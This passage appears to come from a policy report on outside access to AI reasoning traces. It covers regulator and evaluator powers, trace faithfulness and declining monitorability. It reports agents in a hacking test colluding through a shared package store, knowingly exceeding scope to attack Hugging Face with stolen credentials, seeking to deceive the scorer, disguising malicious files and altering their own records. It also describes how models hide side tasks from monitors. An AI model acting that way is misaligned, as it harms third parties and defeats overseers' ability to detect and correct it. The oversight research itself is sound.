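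Architectural details are excluded less strictly. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak them, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it would generally seek to share them, with internal approval, when a risk assessment depended on them. METR's team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

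Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, but not what they covered. This improves on the pilot, where METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant. Other evaluators have fewer rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

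Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. NDTV also reports that experts are concerned that both companies choose their own reviewers.

### Weighing leaks against verification

The risk of distillation depends mainly on how many traces leave the developer's systems. In the case Chen and colleagues cite, curated traces for 1,000 questions were enough to train a strong model. Someone with unrestricted API access could collect that many in an afternoon. If hundreds of accredited researchers had such access, a developer would have good reason to worry that one of them might be careless or dishonest.

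Six people who read traces on company computers pose a much smaller risk of distillation. They could remember and repeat an idea, but they couldn't easily take a training set with them. The developer can also log what they open and limit copying. The risk of distillation is therefore a good reason to supervise access and limit its volume, but not to refuse outside readers altogether.

Some verification might not require people to read the traces. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a "double-blind" test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners. The outside evaluators' questions stay in a cryptographic box so nobody can use them to improve a model before the test. A similar box could in principle run an evaluator's monitor over raw traces and release only the scores.

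That would suit a question the evaluator can define beforehand, such as how often a model mentions that it is being tested. It would suit an accident investigation less well, because the important sentence may be one that nobody thought to search for. Somebody independent has to read the trace in an investigation, and the public has to know what that person was not allowed to see. Trade secrets could justify withholding a passage from publication, but the company should still disclose that it withheld it.

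### The EU AI Office's powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its documentation and any further information necessary to assess compliance, whether or not the provider has agreed to share it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement and notes that providers face fines for failing to answer or for supplying incomplete or misleading information. A request could presumably cover stored traces if they were necessary to assess compliance.

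*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself on two grounds. It may do so to assess compliance when the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline for each demand.

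The detailed rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to a model's weights, the machines it runs on and every level of access that the provider's employees have. Providers must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede an evaluation. The articles on access do not mention reasoning traces, but if employees can read them, the AI Office should be able to as well. A provider that offered only summaries would struggle to argue that this did not impede a study of the model's reasoning.

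These powers are closer to investigation access than to ongoing oversight. The AI Office can act before an incident, but it must state a purpose each time and does not receive a continuous feed. It also can't read traces that no longer exist. In the Lyon case, if the model fell under the Act, the AI Office could run it again in May and read the new traces, but those might not explain what the agent was doing on 1 March.

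The Commission can require a provider to turn off logging of the Commission's access. This prevents the provider from learning which tests the Commission is running and preparing the model for them. It also removes one record of who opened which trace, so the Commission would need its own log if the traces contained personal data.

Outside experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR gained its relevant experience through such agreements, which the Commission would have to consider before appointing it.

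Article 78 of the Act sets the confidentiality duties. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and exercise their powers. They must protect the data and delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. A critique published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the "strictly necessary" standard, which the Act does not define, sets too high a bar for regulators.

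The criticism has some force for raw traces, because an investigator often can't say which ones are necessary before reading them. But dropping the necessity test would be hard to reconcile with the EU's case law on privacy. It might be better to let the AI Office search a defined set of runs, such as one agent's work over one month, and keep only what turns out to matter.

### Government institutes in the UK and US

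The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart test models by agreement with developers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its partnership with the UK institute to include access to proprietary models and data, and joint research on monitoring chains of thought (Google DeepMind, 2025). That research requires some traces, but a research partnership does not give the institute the power to demand a particular trace after an incident.

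In August 2024, the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were also voluntary, so neither institute has a legal power comparable to the one in Article 92.

### Police and litigants

Police and litigants can ask for any relevant record that exists, including a raw trace that no customer has ever seen. In the United States, police would probably need a warrant to read the contents of a customer's conversations, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Carpenter*, a case about phone location records. A grand jury investigating the developer could subpoena the traces of the developer's internal agents. In the EU, police powers to obtain such records come mostly from national law.

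A litigant must show that the trace is relevant. If the laboratory in Lyon sued the developer in a US court, the agent's trace from 1 March would easily pass that test. The judge would probably issue a protective order, as in the OpenAI copyright case, so that the laboratory's lawyers could use the trace in the lawsuit but not publish it. The laboratory might also want traces from the developer's other agents, to show that the developer had ignored earlier warnings, but those would be harder to obtain.

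### Reuse for discipline, product improvement and prosecution

Existing rules put some limits on reusing safety material to discipline employees or improve products. They do much less to keep it from prosecutors.

Suppose a safety reviewer opens a flagged trace from a developer's coding agent. The agent had skipped a security check because an engineer told it to, and the trace includes the engineer's words, "I need this merged tonight." The reviewer wants to know why the agent obeyed, but the engineer's manager might want to use the trace to discipline the engineer.

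In the EU, the main obstacle to reusing traces is the GDPR's purpose limitation principle. A company must specify why it collects personal data and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are connected, the context in which the company collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. If the company had told staff that it read traces only to check its agents, using a trace to punish an employee for a minor shortcut would probably be incompatible, though using it to punish deliberate sabotage might not be.

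The AI Act leaves that protection in place. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2(7), under which EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act. However, an employer can list discipline among its purposes from the start. It would still have to show that reading traces for this purpose was necessary and proportionate, but employees could no longer say they had not been told.

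Most private employers in the United States face no general rule of this kind. California is a partial exception, because its consumer privacy law also covers employees of larger businesses. These businesses may use employees' data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose they disclosed, or to another compatible purpose. Here too, a broadly worded notice may be enough to permit using the data for discipline.

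Contracts are the main limit on using traces for product improvement. A business customer whose contract excludes training can object if the developer trains on traces that its own abuse team opened. No such contract covers the developer's internal agents, and if their traces contain no personal data, the GDPR does not apply either. Only the company's own policy would then prevent a safety team from passing useful examples to the training team.

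A developer accused of breaking the AI Act can see the documents in its case file, which might include a competitor's traces. But the European Commission generally restricts the unredacted versions to named outside lawyers and experts. They may use the documents only in that case or related proceedings under the Act, and must report it if they join the accused company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. These rules should make it difficult to use the case file to distil a competitor's model.

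Prosecution is harder to prevent. Article 78 requires authorities to protect the conduct of criminal proceedings, and leaves in place any duty to provide information under national criminal law. A company might invoke its right not to incriminate itself, but in *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not make a company admit an offence but could demand existing documents. If the same principle applied to AI providers, a stored trace would presumably count as an existing document.

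American law is similarly permissive. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two company officers after one of them answered the government's questions in a related civil case. The Court suggested that the result might differ if the government had brought the civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution. Unless a statute prohibited it, a US safety regulator that obtained a trace for a genuine safety investigation could probably pass it to prosecutors.

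Private evaluators cannot promise much more protection. A confidentiality agreement between METR and a developer would not by itself block a valid subpoena. An evaluator that reads traces on the developer's computers and takes no copies has less to hand over, although a court could still ask for its notes or call its staff as witnesses.

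## How far can a reasoning trace be trusted as evidence?

An incriminating remark in a reasoning trace is usually good evidence, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence. The food wholesaler's agent wrote in step 5 that its login opened personnel files, so an investigator can be fairly sure it had that information when it decided to ask the clerk instead. If the remark were missing, the agent might still have had the information. This became a bigger problem in 2026, when OpenAI released models that write down less of their reasoning and have more control over what they write.

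### Three ways a trace can mislead

A model can settle on an answer and write the justification afterwards. The wholesaler's agent may have settled on "advance" as soon as it read the ledger note, and only then written a few lines about a possible duplicate. One way to test for this is to add a hint to a question and, if the model's answer changes, check whether the trace mentions the hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes such a test by Anthropic from April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often made up reasons for those answers.

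A hint test can show that a trace omits one influence, but it can't show that the rest of the trace is false. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

A trace can also help a model reach the right answer without describing how it got there, because every extra token gives the model another round of computation. Researchers can test for this by replacing part of a trace with other text and letting the model finish. If accuracy holds up, the model did not need those particular words. The test doesn't show what the model was computing while it processed the text. It can also make an important step look unnecessary, because the model may be able to reconstruct that step from the rest of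 the trace.

Finally, a model might use harmless-looking words as a private code, giving its trace a meaning that an ordinary reader can't see. The rewording test on Davies and Bearman's list checks for such a code, but a drop in performance does not prove that one exists, because careless rewording can also lose a number or a condition. If performance stays the same, the model probably did not rely on a code for that task, but it might for another.

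### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured how often models keep writing out their reasoning after they have settled on an answer. They ran nine open models on seven sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, logic, planning and science, and divided each trace into steps. At each step, they estimated how strongly the model favoured the correct answer using the logit lens, a technique that translates the network's internal values into probabilities for possible next words. They treated the model as committed once the probability passed 30%, and then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the trace yet.

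On average, the internal estimate and the text agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the roughly 168,000 mismatches, the internal estimate had stopped changing while the trace still read like deliberation. In 314 problems with such steps, the model's committed answer never changed during one of them. Replacing the text of these steps with other text changed final accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance.

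How often a model's text agreed with its internal estimate depended more on the type of problem than on the model. The two agreed on 91.4% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B in a set of logic problems, but on 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B in a set of planning problems. Traces also tended to be less reliable about timing in the settings where writing them improved accuracy most. A developer therefore can't assume a trace describes the model's reasoning well just because the model performs better with it.

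The experiment has important limits. A probability of 30% is a low threshold for calling an answer settled, though the results were stable for thresholds between 10% and 50%. The method tests only for the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one, which is what an accident investigator would most want to know. The models were also fairly small and answered test questions, whereas the investigator would probably be examining a large model that had been using tools for hours.

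Even so, investigators should be wary of using a trace to establish when a model made its choice. In the Lyon case, the research agent might have decided to use the password before it wrote two paragraphs about whether to use it. Those paragraphs would then be poor evidence of hesitation, but they would still show that the question of permission had come up.

### Why an unfaithful trace can still help a monitor

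A monitor needs only a clue to detect misconduct, not a complete account of the computation. Li, Ma and colleagues tested this with questions that included a hint from a supposed authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the monitor succeeded without anyone having verified that the trace was faithful. However, a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have added nothing in this case.

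Traces are most useful when the task is too hard for the model to do without notes. A model that has to plan a long intrusion in writing will probably leave some of the plan in its trace, even if the trace is incomplete.

A plausible trace can also make a monitor less suspicious, as Brodsky (2026) reported in September in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*. In one simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace, according to Exame. Investigators may therefore want to establish what happened from the tool logs before reading the model's reasons for it.

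### The decline in monitorability in 2026

In March 2026, models still had little control over their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models by telling them, for example, to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't change the style of its trace on request probably can't remove the evidence from it either. Further reinforcement learning reduced one open model's control over its trace by more than a factor of ten.

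By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside several signs that Astra behaves better. The table also includes a test that OpenAI built after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its trace (traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
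| Detection from the trace alone | Higher | Lower at most trace lengths |
| Detection from the trace and actions together | Higher | Lower at most lengths |
| Detection from actions alone | Lower | Higher |
| Flags for serious misconduct in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Trace showed awareness of a possible test in those tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Went beyond the authorised target in the test based on Hugging Face | 48% | 0% |

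Most of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter traces, some empty or nearly so. Much, but not all, of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared long traces of similar length. In some tests on health questions, for instance, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answer, but the reasons in the trace looked independent of it. In coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the workaround as a normal way of organising code, so an investigator who searched Astra's traces for words like "bypass" might find nothing.

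AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may also have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a setting that turns the reasoning off. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI saw no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Tasks that require written reasoning should therefore still be harder to conceal.

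The improvement in detection from actions alone is less reassuring than it looks. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was caught more often because it hid them more clumsily. Astra may also behave better partly because it recognises tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo cautioned that this was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

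AISI's results are also a reason to be cautious about the 0% in OpenAI's test. In simulated security exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

Researchers disagree about why Astra writes less. The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers were alarmed and that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, criticised the coverage. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI denies that Astra's thinking has moved to a hidden layer and says it did not intend the model to write less. Pachocki nevertheless expects monitoring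 to keep getting harder. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report monitorability.

OpenAI's November study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), finds that models with better initial training, and some with changed architectures, can do more without a trace. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The architecture finding is compatible with OpenAI's earlier statement that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control, because controlling a trace is different from working without one. The paper calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.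 Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their traces were not more successful at evading monitors.

Later evidence points in the same direction. OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more awareness of being tested. In early December, thezvi's *AI #197* described it as the latest frontier model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests.

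The evidence for Anthropic's Mythos-class models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon is harder to compare. Most disclosures in Davies and Bearman's audit were partial, so a ranking of the three developers would be unreliable. METR found, reassuringly, that leading models still had to write out long chains of reasoning, but its pilot ended in March, before the release of Mythos 5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

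Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with the company that the risk from misalignment remains low. They are judging the risk of harmful conduct, which can be low even if such conduct would be hard to detect from a trace.

### How training can teach a model to conceal its intentions

A grader that reads the trace during training will change what the model writes there. Suppose a developer trains an agent to answer payment queries, and opening forbidden personnel files helps it answer more of them. The developer adds a grader that deducts points whenever the trace mentions a plan to open those files. The agent could avoid the penalty by leaving the files alone, but then it would answer fewer queries. It could also avoid the penalty by opening them without mentioning the plan, and it would still answer the extra queries, so training will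 tend to favour leaving the plan out of the trace. Rewarding the agent for promising to respect the rules has the same flaw, because it can write the promise and open the files anyway.

Baker and colleagues (2025) first showed this in OpenAI's experiment on models that exploited loopholes. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies in which other kinds of training had a similar effect. In one of them, the effect appeared even though the training supervised only the model's final output, which is the usual way to protect the trace. A likely explanation is that the same network writes both the trace and the answer, so a habit it learns in one can spread to the other.

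Yong and colleagues also found that training can weaken monitoring by accident. They took 15,000 mathematics problems that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had solved correctly and had another model rewrite each trace in the voice of a different character. They then trained gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten traces, which contained no examples of evading a monitor. In the tests, the model had to complete a main task and a hidden side task, while a monitor read the trace for signs of the side task.

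The researchers scored monitorability by multiplying the share of successful side tasks that the monitor caught by the share of innocent runs that it cleared, so a perfect monitor would score 1:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 |
| Retrained, with no instruction to hide the side task | 0.68 |
| Retrained, with an instruction to hide it | 0.22 |

The monitor was set to raise false alarms in about 5% of innocent runs, so a score of 0.22 means it caught roughly a quarter of the side tasks.

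The researchers built a model to have unusual control over its traces, so these numbers do not describe a commercial product. Side tasks that required written reasoning also remained much easier to detect. But the experiment suggests that a developer could damage its monitoring just by training a model to reason in a friendlier style.

### Keeping training graders away from traces

Access rules should therefore cover software as well as people, and the graders that score a model during training should not receive its trace. A separate monitor can read the trace and alert a human, as long as its verdict does not become part of the score. Redwood Research's review of accidental grading at OpenAI shows that traces can reach graders even when the developer means to keep them out. The developer could record what each grader received in each training run, so that an embedded evaluator could check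 that none received traces.

This separation can't be complete. If a monitor finds that agents are opening forbidden files, the developer will want to change the training so that they stop. If the developer keeps changing the training until the monitor finds nothing, it may select a model that hides its conduct, even though no grader ever read a trace. The developer should therefore use evidence that does not depend on the trace, such as tool logs, to check whether the conduct has stopped.

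OpenAI has made the clearest public commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. It has also promised to report monitorability and controllability in its system cards. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading took place for GPT-6 Astra. It also promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring beyond an unspecified limit, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good conduct extends beyond its training. During METR's pilot, Anthropic, Google and Meta also gave assurances about how they had trained their models' reasoning.

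There is a reasonable argument for one exception to the policy of leaving traces alone. A grader could reward a trace for being easy to follow, without considering whether the content is good or bad. An agent that wrote "I will open the forbidden file" in clear English would then score as well as one that wrote "I will ask the clerk". *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists drift away from legible English among the threats to monitoring, and leaving traces alone does nothing to stop that drift. OpenAI is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment.

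Yong and colleagues found that their retrained model was much easier to monitor when instructed to explain its hidden task openly, which gives some support for rewarding legible traces. But their main result was that training that changed only the style of the traces made them less revealing, and a legibility reward could have the same effect. They did not test such a reward directly, because their rewrites aimed for variety of voice rather than clarity. It seems sensible to try legibility rewards on research models first, and to check with planted misconduct whether the traces still mention it. Until that evidence exists, barring graders used in training from reading traces is the safer rule for commercial models.

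### Legal accountability

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) see the decline in monitorability as a legal problem. They argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic agent that sent a false tip to a real police department, and a Gemini model that broke out of a test and hacked several companies.

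The argument is particularly strong in criminal law. An article in Just Security explains that a conviction generally requires proof of a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act. A court can't convict a model, so prosecutors would have to show what people at the developer knew or intended. A trace could help by showing that an agent was following an engineer's instruction, or that earlier runs had contained warnings staff had read. It could also clear the developer, for instance by showing that an outsider had tricked the agent.

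In AISI's tests of Astra, in a set of runs where the model was more likely to exceed its authority, it discussed the scope of the task in every trace and often went beyond it anyway. The readable traces showed that the model had considered the limits before exceeding them, which tool logs alone could not have revealed.

Accountability does not always depend on a trace, however. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, points to California's AB 316, which prevents defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A victim can therefore sue without proving what the model was reasoning about. But the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, and a trace may be important evidence on both. The university laboratory in Lyon might prove from the tool logs that the agent wiped its data,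 but still struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen it.

### Policies to preserve readable reasoning

According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long reasoning trace can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for its reasoning. A developer that serves millions of requests therefore has a strong incentive to choose short traces, especially if its competitors do.

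Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this cost the "monitorability tax" and compare it with the benefit to society of keeping models monitorable. They argue that the right choice among voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements depends on the size of the tax. If readable reasoning added 2% to a developer's costs, companies might stick to a voluntary agreement. If it added 50%, a company that broke the agreement could undercut the others, and governments would probably have to intervene. Developers in a country that acted alone might then lose business to foreign competitors.

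They also recommend three measures that they think would be worthwhile whatever the cost:

- Developers should improve their tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards.
- Governments should build the means to verify compliance before they need them.
- Outside researchers should work on ways to monitor and control new architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

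Publication has already helped, since the public knows about Astra's decline largely because OpenAI reported it. But it did not prevent the decline, and OpenAI still released the model, arguing that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. A mandatory minimum score would have more effect, but it would also tempt developers to train models to pass the test. That training could produce traces that reveal planted misconduct but omit real misconduct. A regulator would need to keep its test cases secret and change them often.

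Researchers are also looking for substitutes for trace monitoring, such as monitors that read a model's activations. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak wrote that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Activations are expensive to store, so a developer that relied on these monitors might have much less to give an investigator months later.

A retention duty alone cannot solve this problem because it does not affect what the model writes in a trace. A developer could keep every trace for ten years and still have many that are empty or that describe a workaround as ordinary coding. The duty might make traces slightly less informative if developers who expect regulators and litigants to read them come to prefer models that write less. In the Lyon case, a six-month rule would ensure that the trace from 1 March still existed in May, but the text might go straight from finding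 the password to logging in, with no reason given for using it.

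## What did access limited to one investigation allow in the Hugging Face case?

In summer 2026, three outside researchers read the raw traces of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face that July. They could explain fairly well what the agents had done and why. Under their terms of access, they could not examine how OpenAI's training had produced such agents or why its staff had not stopped the agents sooner.

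### The attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified security flaw. As proof, the agent retrieves a hidden piece of text called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI counts 198 of the 898 tasks as never solved by any model in its own tests.

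OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But the agents shared a store of software packages, and those with impossible tasks found that they could leave each other messages there. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find information about how the scorer worked.

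The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, then exploited weaknesses in the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

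### The terms of access

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, describe the terms on which OpenAI gave them access.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Events | 26 June to 13 July, as defined by OpenAI. Nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later |
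| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, which OpenAI said were unredacted, and 1.2 million entries from the message board |
| Other data | On request, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Main model | No access. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
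| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from a general account of the scope and terms |

The investigators agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question.

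OpenAI also limited how much of the traces the public could read. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI made no other redactions that were important to their conclusions, except those they noted.

The agents were taking a test, so their transcripts presumably contained no customer conversations and would have been much easier to share than the food wholesaler's.

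### Why the investigators went back twice

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. They got the full copy of the message board only late on the final day.

On the second visit, they tested whether these transcripts were enough. They picked messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. For 15 messages about the attack, they found only three of the writers. OpenAI later found six, and estimated from a larger sample that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. An account based on these transcripts could have missed most of what happened.

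For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected them by searching for the message board's address, so its staff did not have to judge which ones mattered. Wijk and colleagues then repeated the test with 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, and concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

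The third visit substantially changed the findings. The investigators learned only then that agents had altered some of their own records, and only then pieced together how the largest joint projects had developed. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have received a less complete and partly misleading report. Investigation access should therefore last until the investigators can show that their records are reasonably complete, even if that takes longer than planned.

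The delay also matters for retention periods. If OpenAI had deleted every trace after 30 days, the last of the traces from 7 to 13 July would have been gone on 12 August, three days before the third visit.

### What the raw traces added

Action logs and the message board would have been enough to reconstruct much of the attack. The traces were most valuable for explaining it.

| Finding | Main evidence | Could action logs have shown it? |
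|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Board entries and tool calls | Yes |
| The attack grew rapidly on 11 July | Board entries and tool calls | Yes |
| Most agents wanted information about the scorer | Raw traces, with some support from messages | Only in part |
| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Raw traces | No |
| A few agents considered alerting a human, but none did | Raw traces | Only that no agent raised an alert |
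| Agents seldom discussed evading human reviewers | Raw traces | No |

To study motives, the investigators had a model analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as having shown an interest in the scorer and 89 as having shown an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

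The evidence that agents knew they were crossing a limit is more direct. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it." An action log would show both agents attacking Hugging Face, but not that they understood the limit.

The traces also revealed some restraint. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. In an action log, it might look like an agent that had never noticed the attack. A second agent declined to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials.

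A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none of these agents tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it. OpenAI could address the second reason by giving agents a way to report problems. It might not have thought of this with only an action log.

The finding that agents rarely tried to evade human reviewers is weaker, because it is based on the absence of remarks about evasion in the traces. Wijk and colleagues found a few attempts, such as agents giving malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions, and could not rule out more serious ones.

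The investigators were also lucky that the agents had to write to each other. Even without the traces, the messages would have revealed some of the agents' plans and motives. The research agent in the Lyon case worked alone, so nobody could have learned its reasons from messages.

### Using a model to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for a single transcript and more than 30 working years for all 1,300. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol:

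1. They divided the transcripts into sections that the model could read in one go.
2. They described a type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and asked the model to list the relevant entries in each section, explain them and rate their importance from 1 to 5.
3. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up their conclusions.
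4. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

The investigators ran twelve of these searches over the full set. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. It also made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators found some of these errors only after a while and expect others remain.

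GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice because copies of it had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. A second copy of the model then suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

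Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which the model lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model that sympathises with the agents under investigation could distort the findings without lying, by choosing which passages a human sees. Conclusions about motive are especially vulnerable to this because they depend on interpretation. The message counts are safer because others can check them with ordinary software.

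A second reader from another developer would reduce this risk, but OpenAI might refuse to send its raw traces to a competitor. An open model running on OpenAI's computers would avoid that objection. The investigators could also plant transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and measure how much each reader missed.

The analysis works out at about $300 per transcript, although the free credits also covered work on the message board. A small non-profit or university lab could not easily pay $400,000 for one investigation. If it accepts free credits, it depends on the company under investigation for its tools as well as its evidence. A public fund, or a fee that developers pay in advance, would reduce that dependence.

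### Altered records and secure storage

Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. All the changes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler changes.

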